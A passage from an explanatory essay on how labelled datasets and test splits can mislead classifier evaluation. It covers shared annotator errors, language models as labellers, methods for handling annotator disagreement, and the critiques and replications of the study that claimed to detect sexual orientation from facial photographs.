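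Munir and colleagues describe how payment strengthens this habit. Platforms can reject work that departs from the instructions, and the worker then loses the money and may lose access to future jobs. An annotator who recognises the dialect phrase as friendly still has a reason to mark it as harassment if the checker expects that label. Much of this evidence comes from interviews and fieldwork, which show that the pressure exists but not how many labels it changes.

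Unfamiliar annotators can also flag too little. Munir and colleagues cite a study of tweets from vulnerable people in Chicago, in which student annotators saw less aggression than members of the community did. So the site can't correct for its firm's ignorance just by raising the classifier's threshold.

Hiring a second firm may not help much either if the site gives it the same instructions and example answers. In interviews and surveys summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, machine-learning practitioners had thoughtful views on annotator diversity but rarely designed their datasets around it, partly because they could not see whom the annotation companies hired.

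### Language models as annotators

The site could save most of its labelling budget by having a language model label all 10,000 comments and training a small, cheap classifier on those labels. The test score would measure how closely the classifier matches the language model. Today's best models may well label more accurately than hurried crowd workers. But one model's mistakes follow the same patterns across comments, so the classifier can easily learn them.

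In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three small open models, well behind the current best, on tweets with existing labels. According to those labels, 43.0% of a sample of 500 tweets were hate speech. Zephyr, one of the models, also labelled exactly 43.0% as hate speech, because it missed 68 of the hateful tweets (31.6%) and wrongly flagged 68 of the others (23.9%). Checking only the total would not have revealed these errors. The other two models, Mistral and Qwen, labelled 75.2% and 70.6% of the tweets as hate speech.

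Kotte tried four versions of the instructions, including one that stressed safety and one that let the models reason step by step. None corrected the errors across all models. Mistral's estimate ranged from 65.0% to 75.2% depending on the wording, still far above 43.0%.

The three models erred so differently on hate speech that a researcher comparing them would have seen that something was wrong. The same comparison would have been misleading on another of Kotte's tasks, labeling tweets about abortion as for, against or neither. By the existing labels, 67.5% of the tweets were against. Zephyr labeled 27.9% as against, and Mistral and Qwen each labeled 43.9%. All three used "against" too rarely and "neither" too often, so the agreement between Mistral and Qwen would have looked like confirmation that their figure was right.

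Larger commercial models can also favor the same labels. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label social media posts in Bengali and found that the four produced extremely similar distributions of labels. They relied heavily on safe choices, putting about 51.8% of posts in the category "Other" and marking 65.3% as neutral in sentiment. The paper attributes this more to the instructions, which offered a fixed list of categories, than to any one model. As Zephyr's case shows, similar totals don't prove that the models gave the same label to the same post. Still, a developer should check before counting four such models as four independent sources.

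People who review a model's labels judge less independently than people who label from scratch. According to Munir and colleagues, companies increasingly ask workers to check machine-generated labels instead of producing their own, and workers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion. If the site's moderators saw "harassment" already filled in beside the dialect phrase, more of them would probably leave it there.

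Using a model to clean human labels has a related risk. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that cleaning the data used to choose between versions of a model led to better choices. But it warns against cleaning a test set this way before comparing different kinds of model, because the comparison may favour those most similar to the model that did the cleaning.

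### Testing on new annotators

Engineers can find errors specific to a label source by keeping that source out of training. The easiest way is to hold out annotators, so that one group of people labels the training items and another group labels the test items.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested models on examples written by people whose work was not in the training data, using three language-understanding datasets. The clearest result came from OpenBookQA, a set of 5,457 science questions written by 84 people, one of whom wrote 24% of them. The researchers chose five groups of five people who had each written few questions. For each group, they trained a model on everyone else's questions and tested it on the group's. Accuracy was between 12 and 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy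 fell for some groups and rose for others.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the unseen people had simply written harder questions. For each of the most productive writers, they moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples from the test set to the training set. If the examples were hard in themselves, this should have made little difference. In OpenBookQA and a second dataset, CommonsenseQA, accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had benefited from learning that person's style. In the third, MNLI, accuracy hardly changed. MNLI is far larger and has 380 contributors, so its models may have depended less on any one of them.

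These annotators wrote the examples as well as the answers, so the drops are more like those for unseen tweet authors than the effect of a shared labelling mistake. Geva and colleagues propose that different annotators supply the training and test sets, and that recommendation still applies here. For the discussion site, this would reveal the odd habits of a few prolific annotators, but not the dialect error, which everyone at the firm makes.

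### Testing on new instructions

Researchers can also change the instructions or the form that annotators fill in. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) took 3,000 tweets from the first of the two collections that Sap and colleagues had studied. They recruited 917 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the task. The versions used the same tweets and the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and differed only in how the questions were arranged.

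| How Kern and colleagues arranged the questions | Labels saying "offensive" | Labels saying "hate speech" |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

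So a site could report a quarter more hate speech just by rearranging its form. Kern and colleagues then trained separate models on the labels from each version and tested each model on the labels from all five. If every version had produced its own learnable errors, a model should have scored best on labels from the version it was trained on. The scores varied with the training and test labels, but models did no better when both came from the same version.

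This result limits the argument about label monoculture, because a labelling process can change the labels without creating a pattern that a classifier can copy. Much of the difference was probably noise, since Kern and colleagues collected only three answers per tweet from each version. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the most common hate speech labels from any two versions agreed at 0.48 to 0.60. The models' predictions agreed at 0.75 to 0.84, so the models evidently reproduced only part of the disagreement. All five versions used the same tutorial, recruitment platform and country, so any error that came from those would appear in all of them. A stricter test would have new annotators work from a different rulebook.

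### Testing on another country or institution

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compares how people from Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States labelled the same 1,580 English posts, a dataset called CREHate. Five people from each country judged whether each post was hateful, and the majority decided that country's label. The five countries' labels matched on only 56.2% of the posts.

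That figure probably makes nationality look more important than it is. Panels from two countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, but any two panels of five people will disagree sometimes. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random panels of five from the 25 people who had judged each post. Average agreement between countries was 2.58 standard deviations lower than between these mixed panels. With 1,580 posts, one standard deviation can be at most about one percentage point, so the mixed panels agreed on no more than about 81% of posts, and separating the panels by country lowered agreement by at most two or three points on average.

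Annotators from Australia and the United Kingdom agreed on 83.7% of posts, but those from Singapore and South Africa agreed on only 74.0%. Even this gap may not be purely cultural, because Singapore's annotators came from a different recruitment platform than everyone else's, and their labels tended to be the most unusual. The study is still good evidence that annotators from different countries can label the same post differently, particularly when it involves local slang or local targets of abuse.

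Some companies already use separate sources for practical reasons. *AutoNLU* (2021) describes a tool for debugging programs that interpret users' requests. People following linguists' instructions create the training data, while outside vendors often help label the test data. The tool flags a possible labelling error when the same request has different labels in the two sets and the program's confidence in its answer is at least 90%. Such errors were a surprisingly common cause of apparent bugs. If one team had labelled both copies, it might well have made the same mistake twice, leaving no conflict for the tool to detect.

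For the discussion site, a useful test could be quite small. The engineers draw 400 of the 2,000 test comments at random and recruit new annotators elsewhere, including people who know the dialects that the site's members use. The new annotators get the site's definition of harassment but not the firm's rulebook, model answers or labels. In the invented case, if the new labels are all correct, the engineers should expect roughly these results:

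| Result for the 400 comments | Expected number |
|---|---|
| The firm, the classifier and the new annotators all agree | 300 |
| The firm and the classifier agree, but the new annotators differ | 60 |
| The classifier differs from the firm, and the new annotators side with the firm | 40 |

The ordinary test already counts the comments in the last row as classifier errors. It does not flag the 60 comments in the middle row, so someone should read them. If nearly all are in one dialect, the firm and the classifier probably share an error. If they have little in common, the new annotators may just have been careless.

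The comparison alone can't show whether the firm or the new annotators are right, so the better-informed panel suggested earlier would have to decide. Even if the two groups agree, they may share the same mistake. The engineers can reduce that risk by choosing annotators who differ from the firm's staff in whatever way seems most likely to matter, so people who know the dialect are more useful here than a second large firm.

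### How much agreement is suspicious

It would be convenient to measure label monoculture directly, by checking whether annotators or models agree more than independent ones would. The difficulty is in deciding how much independent ones would agree. If two labellers are right on shares p₁ and p₂ of the comments and their errors are unrelated, their expected agreement on yes-or-no labels is:

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

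If two labellers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of comments. But if 80% of the comments are easy enough that both always get them right, and each labeller is independently right half the time on the other 20%, they agree on 90% of comments. Each is still right 90% of the time overall, so the extra eight points come entirely from some comments being harder than others.

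In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the answers of 72 language models on one set of exam questions and 451 on another. Earlier methods had suggested that the models agreed far more than independent ones would. Once Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of the questions, much of the excess disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than independent ones would. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of independence can explain away any amount of agreement.

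Jo and colleagues' second experiment had the opposite result. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed to have little in common beyond their ability. After they added other companies' models, the similarities among OpenAI's became visible. With only similar models to compare, the method had treated a question that they all got wrong as a hard question. "Measuring monoculture is hard precisely when monoculture exists," they write. They advise researchers to justify their choice of baseline and models in advance, and to check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

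Jo and colleagues knew the right answers to the exam questions, but the discussion site has no correct answers for harassment to check its labels against. An analyst who has only the firm's labels can't distinguish a comment that misleads all the firm's annotators from one that is obviously harassment. A single number for the firm's "monoculture" would therefore mean little. Comparing the firm's labels with other people's labels for the same comments is more informative.

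### When one source is enough

Under label monoculture, a test split can't reveal errors in the labels, but the labels may still be correct. If the firm's labels are correct, the classifier's 90% is a fair estimate of how often it is right about harassment. Similarly, a hospital can take every label in a dataset from one blood test with little concern if other researchers have already compared the test with independent evidence of the disease. Repeating that comparison for every new classifier would be wasteful.

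A single rulebook can also be the right choice when the classifier is meant to apply a specific rule. Suppose the site bans comments that reveal someone's home address and wants a classifier to find them. Smart and colleagues contrast asking annotators whether a statement offends them with asking whether it has features on the customer's checklist. This job calls for the checklist. If a second firm also counted work addresses, testing on its labels would lower the classifier's score without revealing any fault in the classifier.

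The site would still need to check whether the annotators follow the rule. They might all overlook addresses written in an unfamiliar format, and the classifier would learn to overlook them too. Here the best second source is whoever wrote the rule. That person could label a few hundred test comments without seeing the firm's answers, and the engineers could then look for cases where the firm and the classifier made the same mistake.

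## When people disagree and one label is kept

New annotators can expose a mistake that everyone at the firm makes. The firm's annotators also disagree among themselves, and a dataset that keeps only the majority label doesn't record where they disagreed.

### What a vote leaves out

Suppose that five of the firm's annotators judged each of the 2,000 test comments at the invented discussion site, and that they voted like this:

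| | Majority says harassment | Majority says not harassment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 100 | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| Four against one | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Three against two | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |

A classifier that reproduced every majority label would score 100%, but it would match only 8,800 of the 10,000 individual answers (88%). On the 600 comments labelled harassment, it would match 2,200 of the 3,000 answers (73%).

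The site's real classifier disagrees with the majority label on 200 comments. If all of those were three-to-two votes, it agrees with 86% of individual answers. If as many as possible were unanimous, it agrees with 78%. Its accuracy is 90% in both cases, because an error counts the same whether three annotators chose the majority label or all five did.

In real data, disagreement also tends to be concentrated in the category that matters most. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a collection of about 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement score of 92%. Most annotators labeled 5% of the tweets hate speech, but all of them agreed on that label for only 1.3%. Outvoted annotators may not be a random selection either. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which combined labels agreed disproportionately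 with white annotators.

Voting is still a good way to correct careless mistakes. If each annotator independently gets a clear comment right 80% of the time, a majority vote among five gets it right 94% of the time. But suppose 40% of people sincerely think that a comment is harmless. A majority of five people chosen at random will then call it harmless 32% of the time, so the label depends partly on which annotators were chosen. Adding annotators makes the result more predictable, but 40% of people still disagree with it.

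### The disagreement deconvolution

Some of the outvoted answers are slips, so counting all of them as objections would make a classifier look worse than it is. Gordon and colleagues propose a four-step method for removing the slips and keeping the rest. They want to score a classifier against each annotator's primary label, the label that person would give most often if they judged the same item attentively many times with no memory of earlier answers.

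1. Estimate how often annotators contradict themselves. Many projects show a person the same item twice to check their attention. Let r be the share of these pairs in which the two answers differ, and let f be the flip rate, the chance that an answer differs from the primary label. On a yes-or-no question, two answers differ when exactly one of them is a flip, so r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives:

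f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

2. Correct the label distribution. If p is the share of annotators who chose a category and K is the number of categories, the corrected share is:

p* = max(p − f/(K − 1), 0) / (1 − K × f/(K − 1))

3. Draw a new test set. For each item, draw at least ten labels at random according to the corrected shares.

4. Rescore the classifier. It still gives one output per item, but the test now compares that output with every drawn label.

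If six of ten annotators call a comment harassment, and people contradict themselves on 18% of repeated comments like it, the flip rate is (1 − √0.64)/2 = 0.10. The corrected share for "harassment" is (0.60 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20) = 62.5%, and the share for "not harassment" is (0.40 − 0.10)/0.80 = 37.5%. A classifier that flags the comment gets 62.5% of the credit on average, instead of the full credit an ordinary test would give.

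The majority grows because flips make a split look closer than it is. If 500 people really consider the comment harassment, 300 do not, and a tenth of each group flips, then 50 people leave the larger side and 30 join it. The count becomes 480 to 320, or six to four.

With the same flip rate, the formula turns a nine-to-one vote into a unanimous one because it treats the lone dissent as a slip. That would be a mistake if the dissenter would give the same answer every time, but this can't easily be checked because few comments have enough repeated annotations to estimate their own flip rate. Gordon and colleagues therefore pool comments with similar splits. In Jigsaw's public dataset of toxic comments, which has about 100,000 repeated annotations, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time on comments with roughly a six-to-four vote. That implies a flip rate of 0.176 and a corrected split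 of about 65 to 35.

For datasets without repeats, the researchers use a technique from film recommendation that predicts each annotator's answers from those of similar annotators. They take its error rate as the estimate of f.

### What the correction did to the scores

Gordon and colleagues tried the method on three social tasks and two classic ones. They scored an "oracle", an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label and so gets a perfect score on an ordinary test.

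| Task in Gordon and colleagues' study | Measure | Oracle's score against all individual answers | Oracle's score after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Toxic comments | Precision | 71% | 77% |
| Toxic comments | Recall | 41% | 49% |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
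| Objects in small photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

A majority label loses little when people name objects or word meanings, but a great deal when they judge toxicity. The credibility figure is the least reliable because it comes from 50 articles with no repeated questions. The choice of estimate also affects the results. On toxic comments, the recommendation technique gave the oracle an AUC of 0.81 instead of 0.73.

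The study's best-known result, a fall in toxicity performance from 0.95 to 0.73 ROC AUC, compares two different classifiers. The 0.95 is the reported score of a real model against majority labels, and the 0.73 is the score of the oracle, which Gordon and colleagues present as the best any classifier could reach once disagreement counts. They also trained a popular model from a Kaggle competition and scored that same model both ways. Its AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726, and its recall from 83% to 50%.

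The oracle's 0.73 may not be the highest possible AUC. Always siding with the majority gives the highest possible accuracy, but AUC measures ranking. Because the oracle only answers yes or no, it ranks a comment that 40% of people find toxic the same as one that nobody minds. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who object could have a higher AUC. But the site would still have to delete each comment or leave it up, and its decisions would still upset many people.

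The correction is only partly accurate. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 577 comments that some annotators had judged at least three times, taking each person's most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction brought accuracy 27% closer to the value calculated from these labels, and AUC 36% closer. It also doesn't remove errors that annotators make consistently, such as misreading the dialect, because annotators who make them don't contradict themselves.

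The oracle requires little data, so the site could collect several answers for each of about 1,000 comments, including some repeats, and measure how much its annotators disagree before it pays for 10,000 labels.

### Noise, information or a rule

Whether a low corrected score is a fault in the labels depends on what disagreement means, and researchers take several positions on this.

The traditional approach treats disagreement as error. Much later work follows a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It starts with provisional labels, uses them to estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake, recalculates the labels with more weight on reliable annotators, and repeats until the results settle. This can work better than a simple vote when some annotators are careless. But Xu and Jurgens (2026) explain in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, that such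 models assume one true label per item and attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators. An annotator who consistently holds a minority view therefore tends to lose influence over the labels.

Plank proposes the term "human label variation" for differences that are plausible rather than mistaken, and avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the answers can't all be right. Perspectivism is a programme for keeping such differences. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) distinguish a weak version, which gathers many opinions but may still reduce them to one label, from a strong version, which keeps all of them through training and testing. They acknowledge that this costs more, fits poorly with standard methods and makes validation harder.

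Perspectivism has had the most trouble with validation. Plank observed in 2022 that most papers with new methods for learning from variation in labels still scored those methods against single labels. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that this happens because the finished system usually gives one output and researchers lack other ways to judge it.

One alternative is to have the classifier predict the distribution of people's answers and measure how much it overlaps with the actual distribution. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that such measures do not assess the quality of decisions. If six out of ten people label a comment "harassment", a classifier that predicts a 60% share for that label gets a perfect score, but the site still has to decide whether to delete the comment.

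In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues argue that how to treat disagreement between annotators depends on what the dataset is for. Descriptive annotation asks people for their own opinions and expects them to differ. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one written standard, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the standard or that the standard is unclear. A project that chooses neither gets labels that mix opinion with rule-following and serve neither purpose well.

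They demonstrated the contrast by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups, which all labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The table measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What Röttger and colleagues gave each group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
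| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than asking people how they felt. Only the detailed guidelines made people consistent. A dataset's makers therefore can't assume that their labels follow a rule just because they gave annotators a short definition.

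### Harassment, a legal definition and a diagnosis

For harassment, the site may need both kinds of label. If it wants to know how members experience a comment, it should ask many of them and keep their answers. If it wants to enforce its rules, it should have trained people apply them. A crude joke might correctly be labeled "allowed" in one column and "40% of members find this harassing" in another. Treating disagreement as error to be removed works badly here, since it would discard the answers of that 40% as unreliable.

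A legal definition calls for prescriptive labels. Röttger notes that many definitions of hate speech limit it to abuse of groups protected by laws such as Britain's Equality Act 2010. Annotators using such a definition have to set aside whether they are personally offended, and the majority label can still be wrong if most of them misread the law. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends recording which guideline each label rests on. A reviewer could then see whether two annotators interpreted the comment or the rule differently.

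The wording of the question also affects the labels. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which some people judged whether an outfit had certain features, and others judged whether it broke a dress code that banned those features. People were less likely to report a violation than to report the features, so a classifier trained on the factual answers would enforce the code more strictly than people would. Even detailed legal definitions leave room for interpretation, so careful experts will still disagree about some comments. For those comments, recording the split represents the experts' judgments more accurately than a single label does.

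A diagnosis often concerns a fact that does not depend on a vote, such as whether a tumour is malignant. Most disagreement then means that someone is wrong, but a vote may not correct the error, because the minority can be right on hard cases. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which 13 experts each diagnosed 427 radiological images. None agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images. In another study they cite, disagreement over identifying Parkinson's disease exceeded 50%, and group deliberation could not eliminate it.

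Perspectivism is useful for diagnosis mainly as a record of uncertainty. If eight of 13 doctors see cancer, the patient still either has it or does not. Their disagreement is a reason to seek better evidence, such as a biopsy or the later course of the illness, and to use that evidence for the test labels. Where a diagnosis depends on an agreed cut-off, as with grades of severity, detailed written criteria may also help.

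### Choosing a jury

A site that collects opinions still has to turn them into decisions. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) compares the annotators behind a majority label to an "implicit jury", which moderators rarely get to choose. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues built a system that lets moderators choose the jury. It learns from each annotator's past answers to predict how that person would judge a new comment. A moderator specifies a jury of, say, 12 people by gender, race and political views. The system then draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's answer and reports the median verdict.

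In a test of Jury Learning, eighteen moderators of online communities chose the mix of annotators whose predicted ratings would decide whether a comment was toxic. The proportion of non-white members in their juries was 2.9 times that in the dataset's own pool, and the proportion of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of jury therefore clearly affects decisions, but a community may not prefer the changed ones. The system also predicted individual jurors' toxicity ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

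The jurors never see the new comments, so the jury's verdict depends on how well the system predicts their answers. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms for predicting individual annotators on 46 datasets. Predictions were generally worse for people who disagreed more with others. A jury chosen to include these people, whose views a majority vote leaves out, may therefore represent them badly. Having more answers from a person was not significantly associated with better predictions.

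Careless annotators may account for part of this pattern, since they also disagree with everyone and no algorithm can predict a random answer. Whether dissenters are careless or hold unpopular opinions, an average score over all jurors can hide poor predictions for them, so the site should report their results separately.

### Separating slips, ambiguity and viewpoint

Researchers have recently tried to explain why particular disagreements arise. Xu and Jurgens sort the causes into the item, the task and the annotator, and find that existing models neglect the first two. They also cite a 2025 study in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks, which would imply a flip rate of about 0.15 on a yes-or-no question.

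Repeated answers show that a person wavered but not why. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) also asked for reasons in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and labeled whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They could choose more than one label and explained each in a sentence. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own explanation.

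One pair, for example, began with a statement that a newspaper insert might cost as little as five or six cents. An annotator first decided that this contradicted a price of up to $5, but rejected that reasoning on review because a low minimum doesn't limit the maximum.

By this standard, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors, or 15%. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and an average of 1.5 labels per pair remained. Much of the variation therefore came from opinions people had thought through, at least on these sentences, which came from a collection that already had mixed labels. The review can still give wrong results, because people may stand by a misreading or give up a reasonable answer after seeing that the others disagree.

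*From Ground Truth to Measurement* uses the same data to examine whether a task has one shared truth or several. Its statistical model predicts whether a reviewer will accept a label and divides the variation among items, labellers, reviewers, and labeller-reviewer pairs. If most of the variation comes from items, everyone probably finds the same cases hard, but if most comes from people and pairs, people may hold different but stable views.

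The paper favours the second reading, but the evidence is thin. Ratings varied only slightly more between reviewers (a standard deviation of 1.08) than between items (0.97), and there were only four reviewers, some of whom may simply have been stricter than others. Ratings also varied between reviewer-labeller pairs (0.48), but in four of the 16 pairs people were reviewing their own labels, which they may have been readier to accept. The paper also warns that two people can agree consistently because they learned from the same examples.

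That warning applies widely, because a stable pattern of disagreement does not prove that a viewpoint is valid. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists annotators' biases, an ambiguous codebook and a flawed theory among the causes of systematic disagreement. Still, pure error seems to account for a minority of the disagreement in some subjective tasks. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of people's preferences among AI responses. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were purely annotation error.

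### What the test set has to record

Nobody can make these distinctions from a file of majority labels. The discussion site would have to collect more information about at least some of its test comments.

| What the site records | What this helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Every answer, with an anonymous code for the person | One unusually strict annotator from a general split |
| The same person's answer a month later | Slips and indecision from settled opinions |
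| Answers from the same people on all the comments | Confusing comments from lasting differences between people |
| A short reason for each answer, which its author later reviews | Misreadings from considered judgements |
| Answers with and without the surrounding conversation | Missing context from different ideas of harassment |

The site also needs to catch careless annotators without punishing dissent. It could mix in a few items so clear that no reasonable person would disagree about them, a solution Fleisig and colleagues mention.

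Cabitza and colleagues suggest at least 12 annotators per item to get a statistically significant majority on a yes-or-no question. Röttger and colleagues think it takes dozens or even hundreds to represent the range of opinion in a population. Few projects can collect that many labels for every comment, but a subset may be enough. If 20 members each judge the same 200 comments and repeat 50 of them a month later, the site collects 5,000 answers, half the 10,000 in its original test set. A self-contradiction rate of 18% on the 1,000 repeats would have a margin of error of about ±2.4 points, or somewhat more because each person's answers are related.

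If members mostly give the same answers when asked again, give sensible reasons and still disagree with each other, buying more labels will not produce a single right answer. The site then has to choose a jury or write a rule, and say which it did whenever it reports the classifier's score.

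## Accurate predictions that rest on something else

Even if the discussion site chooses its jury carefully and everyone accepts the resulting labels, a classifier could match those labels without responding to harassment. The fourth premise of the claim about the phenomenon is that the classifier does not do this.

If most of the harassment in the dataset happened in threads about politics, a classifier could get part of its score by flagging comments that name a politician. Such a feature is a shortcut, meaning that it occurs with the label in the dataset but doesn't make the label true. A random split puts political threads in both the training and test sets, so the shortcut works equally well in both. The held-out score is evidence that something in these comments predicts the label, but it doesn't identify what, so it gives little reason to expect that the classifier will find harassment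 in a thread about cooking.

### Photographs from a dating site

The best-known dispute over this difference concerns a 2018 paper in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a neural network could guess people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces better than human judges could. They took 35,326 photographs of white people from profiles on a US dating site and labelled each person gay or straight by the gender they were seeking. About half of the photographs showed gay people.

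Wang and Kosinski cropped each photograph to the face and passed it through VGG-Face, a neural network that other researchers had built to recognise individual celebrities. The network turns a face into several thousand numbers. Wang and Kosinski condensed these and used logistic regression to predict the label, with separate models for men and women.

On photographs held out of training, the classifier had an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. Given one gay man and one straight man, it could therefore tell which was gay 81% of the time. With five photographs of each person, the AUC rose to 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. People who judged the same photographs reached 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women.

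A second classifier used only the positions of points on the eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth and outline of the face. The outline alone gave an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women. Grooming can hardly change the outline of a face, so Wang and Kosinski took this result as support for prenatal hormone theory, which attributes sexual orientation to hormone levels in the womb. They argued that the same hormones shape the face, so gay men should have more feminine faces on average and lesbians more masculine ones. The average faces in their data fitted this prediction.

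A held-out score is enough to support the claim that a classifier can predict from photographs whether people are gay or straight. Attributing that accuracy to face shape also requires that the photographs show the true shape of people's faces, and that gay and straight people not differ in how they pose, dress or choose a picture.

### Makeup, glasses and camera angle

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argued in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* that gay and straight people differ in grooming and habits that can affect how they look in photos. They noticed eyeshadow on the straight woman but not on the lesbian in Wang and Kosinski's average faces, and glasses on the gay man but not on the straight one. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits, and the answers confirmed these patterns and several others.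 Straight men under 31 were 75% more likely than their gay peers to have prominent facial hair and 39% more likely to work outdoors, which could explain why straight men's faces were darker in the averages without any reference to testosterone.

Given one lesbian and one straight woman from the survey, a rule based only on eyeshadow correctly identifies the lesbian 63% of the time. Adding six questions, on topics such as lipstick, hair length and liking how one looks in glasses, raises this to 70%, almost the same as the classifier's 71%. Using only height, a physical trait that does differ between the two groups, gives 51%.

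Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attributed the differences in face shape to camera angle. A photograph taken from below enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead, and they suggested that straight men tend to take selfies from this angle, while straight women tend to take them from above. VGG-Face is supposed to ignore details like camera angle so that it can recognise a person in any photograph. But they cite a researcher who used its output to tell smiling faces from neutral ones with 92% accuracy, and to identify faces turned to the right with no mistakes in 576 images.

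The survey shows that presentation could account for the women's score, but not that the classifier relied on it. The essay has no such comparison for men, whose score was higher. The camera-angle argument is weaker still, because its evidence for how people held their cameras comes from the same average faces it is meant to explain.

### What the replications added

Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the experiment with 20,910 new photographs from dating sites in many countries. Leuner also reduced each face to a five-by-five grid of coloured squares, in which nobody could make out a nose or a jaw.

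| What Leuner's classifiers used | AUC for men | AUC for women |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph, through VGG-Face | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Three photographs, through VGG-Face | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Positions of facial points in one photograph | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| One photograph reduced to 25 coloured squares | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The 25 squares worked as well as the positions of the facial points. Leuner suggests several possible reasons, including makeup, lighting and the type of phone. The outline of the face, on which Wang and Kosinski based much of their argument, was among the least useful parts for Leuner's classifiers.

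Another possible shortcut lies in where the photographs came from. Leuner's first dating site had too few gay members, so Leuner added one site for gay men and another for lesbians. More than 90% of the photographs of gay people that Leuner downloaded came from these two sites, and all of those of straight people came from the first. Websites compress images in different ways, and Leuner acknowledges that a classifier might detect this. If the final selection kept the same proportions, a program that recognised only the website would reach an AUC of about 0.95. Leuner's classifiers scored much lower, so they can't have recognised the website reliably, but it may have contributed to their scores. (Leuner also seems to have split photographs rather than people at random, which risks leakage.)

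Some of Leuner's tests are evidence against the simplest versions of the rival explanation. When Leuner balanced the men so that equal shares of both groups had facial hair, the AUC barely changed, and the same happened with glasses. Head angle was only weakly related to sexual orientation. Leuner also tested selfies that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had taken of themselves in stereotypically gay and straight styles. The classifiers gave both pictures of each person the same label, but there were only three pairs, and Leuner notes that lighting, background and clothing colour were similar.

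In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), Dawei Wang masked dating-site photographs until the face was gone and only a thin border of background remained. A classifier could still predict sexual orientation better than chance. Another classifier also beat chance using just three numbers, the brightness of the red, green and blue in the image. Wang's dissertation, *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), lists shortcut learning among the problems this line of research uncovered.

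These results show that a classifier can score well without a face, so a good score alone is no reason to believe that face shape contributes. Face shape may still contribute, since a classifier can use several cues at once.

The original figures are also in some doubt. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, describes an anonymous reanalysis of the data that Wang and Kosinski put online. After shuffling the data and repeating the published selection procedure, the analysts could not reproduce the reported numbers of people, and every AUC was below 0.57. Gelman had not checked the analysis. An AUC this close to 0.5 could also mean that the shuffling separated some people's labels from their photographs, so somebody needs to inspect the code before blaming the original study. Leuner and Dawei Wang both used other data, so the finding that dating photographs predict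 orientation does not depend on whether the reanalysis is right.

### The reply to the critics

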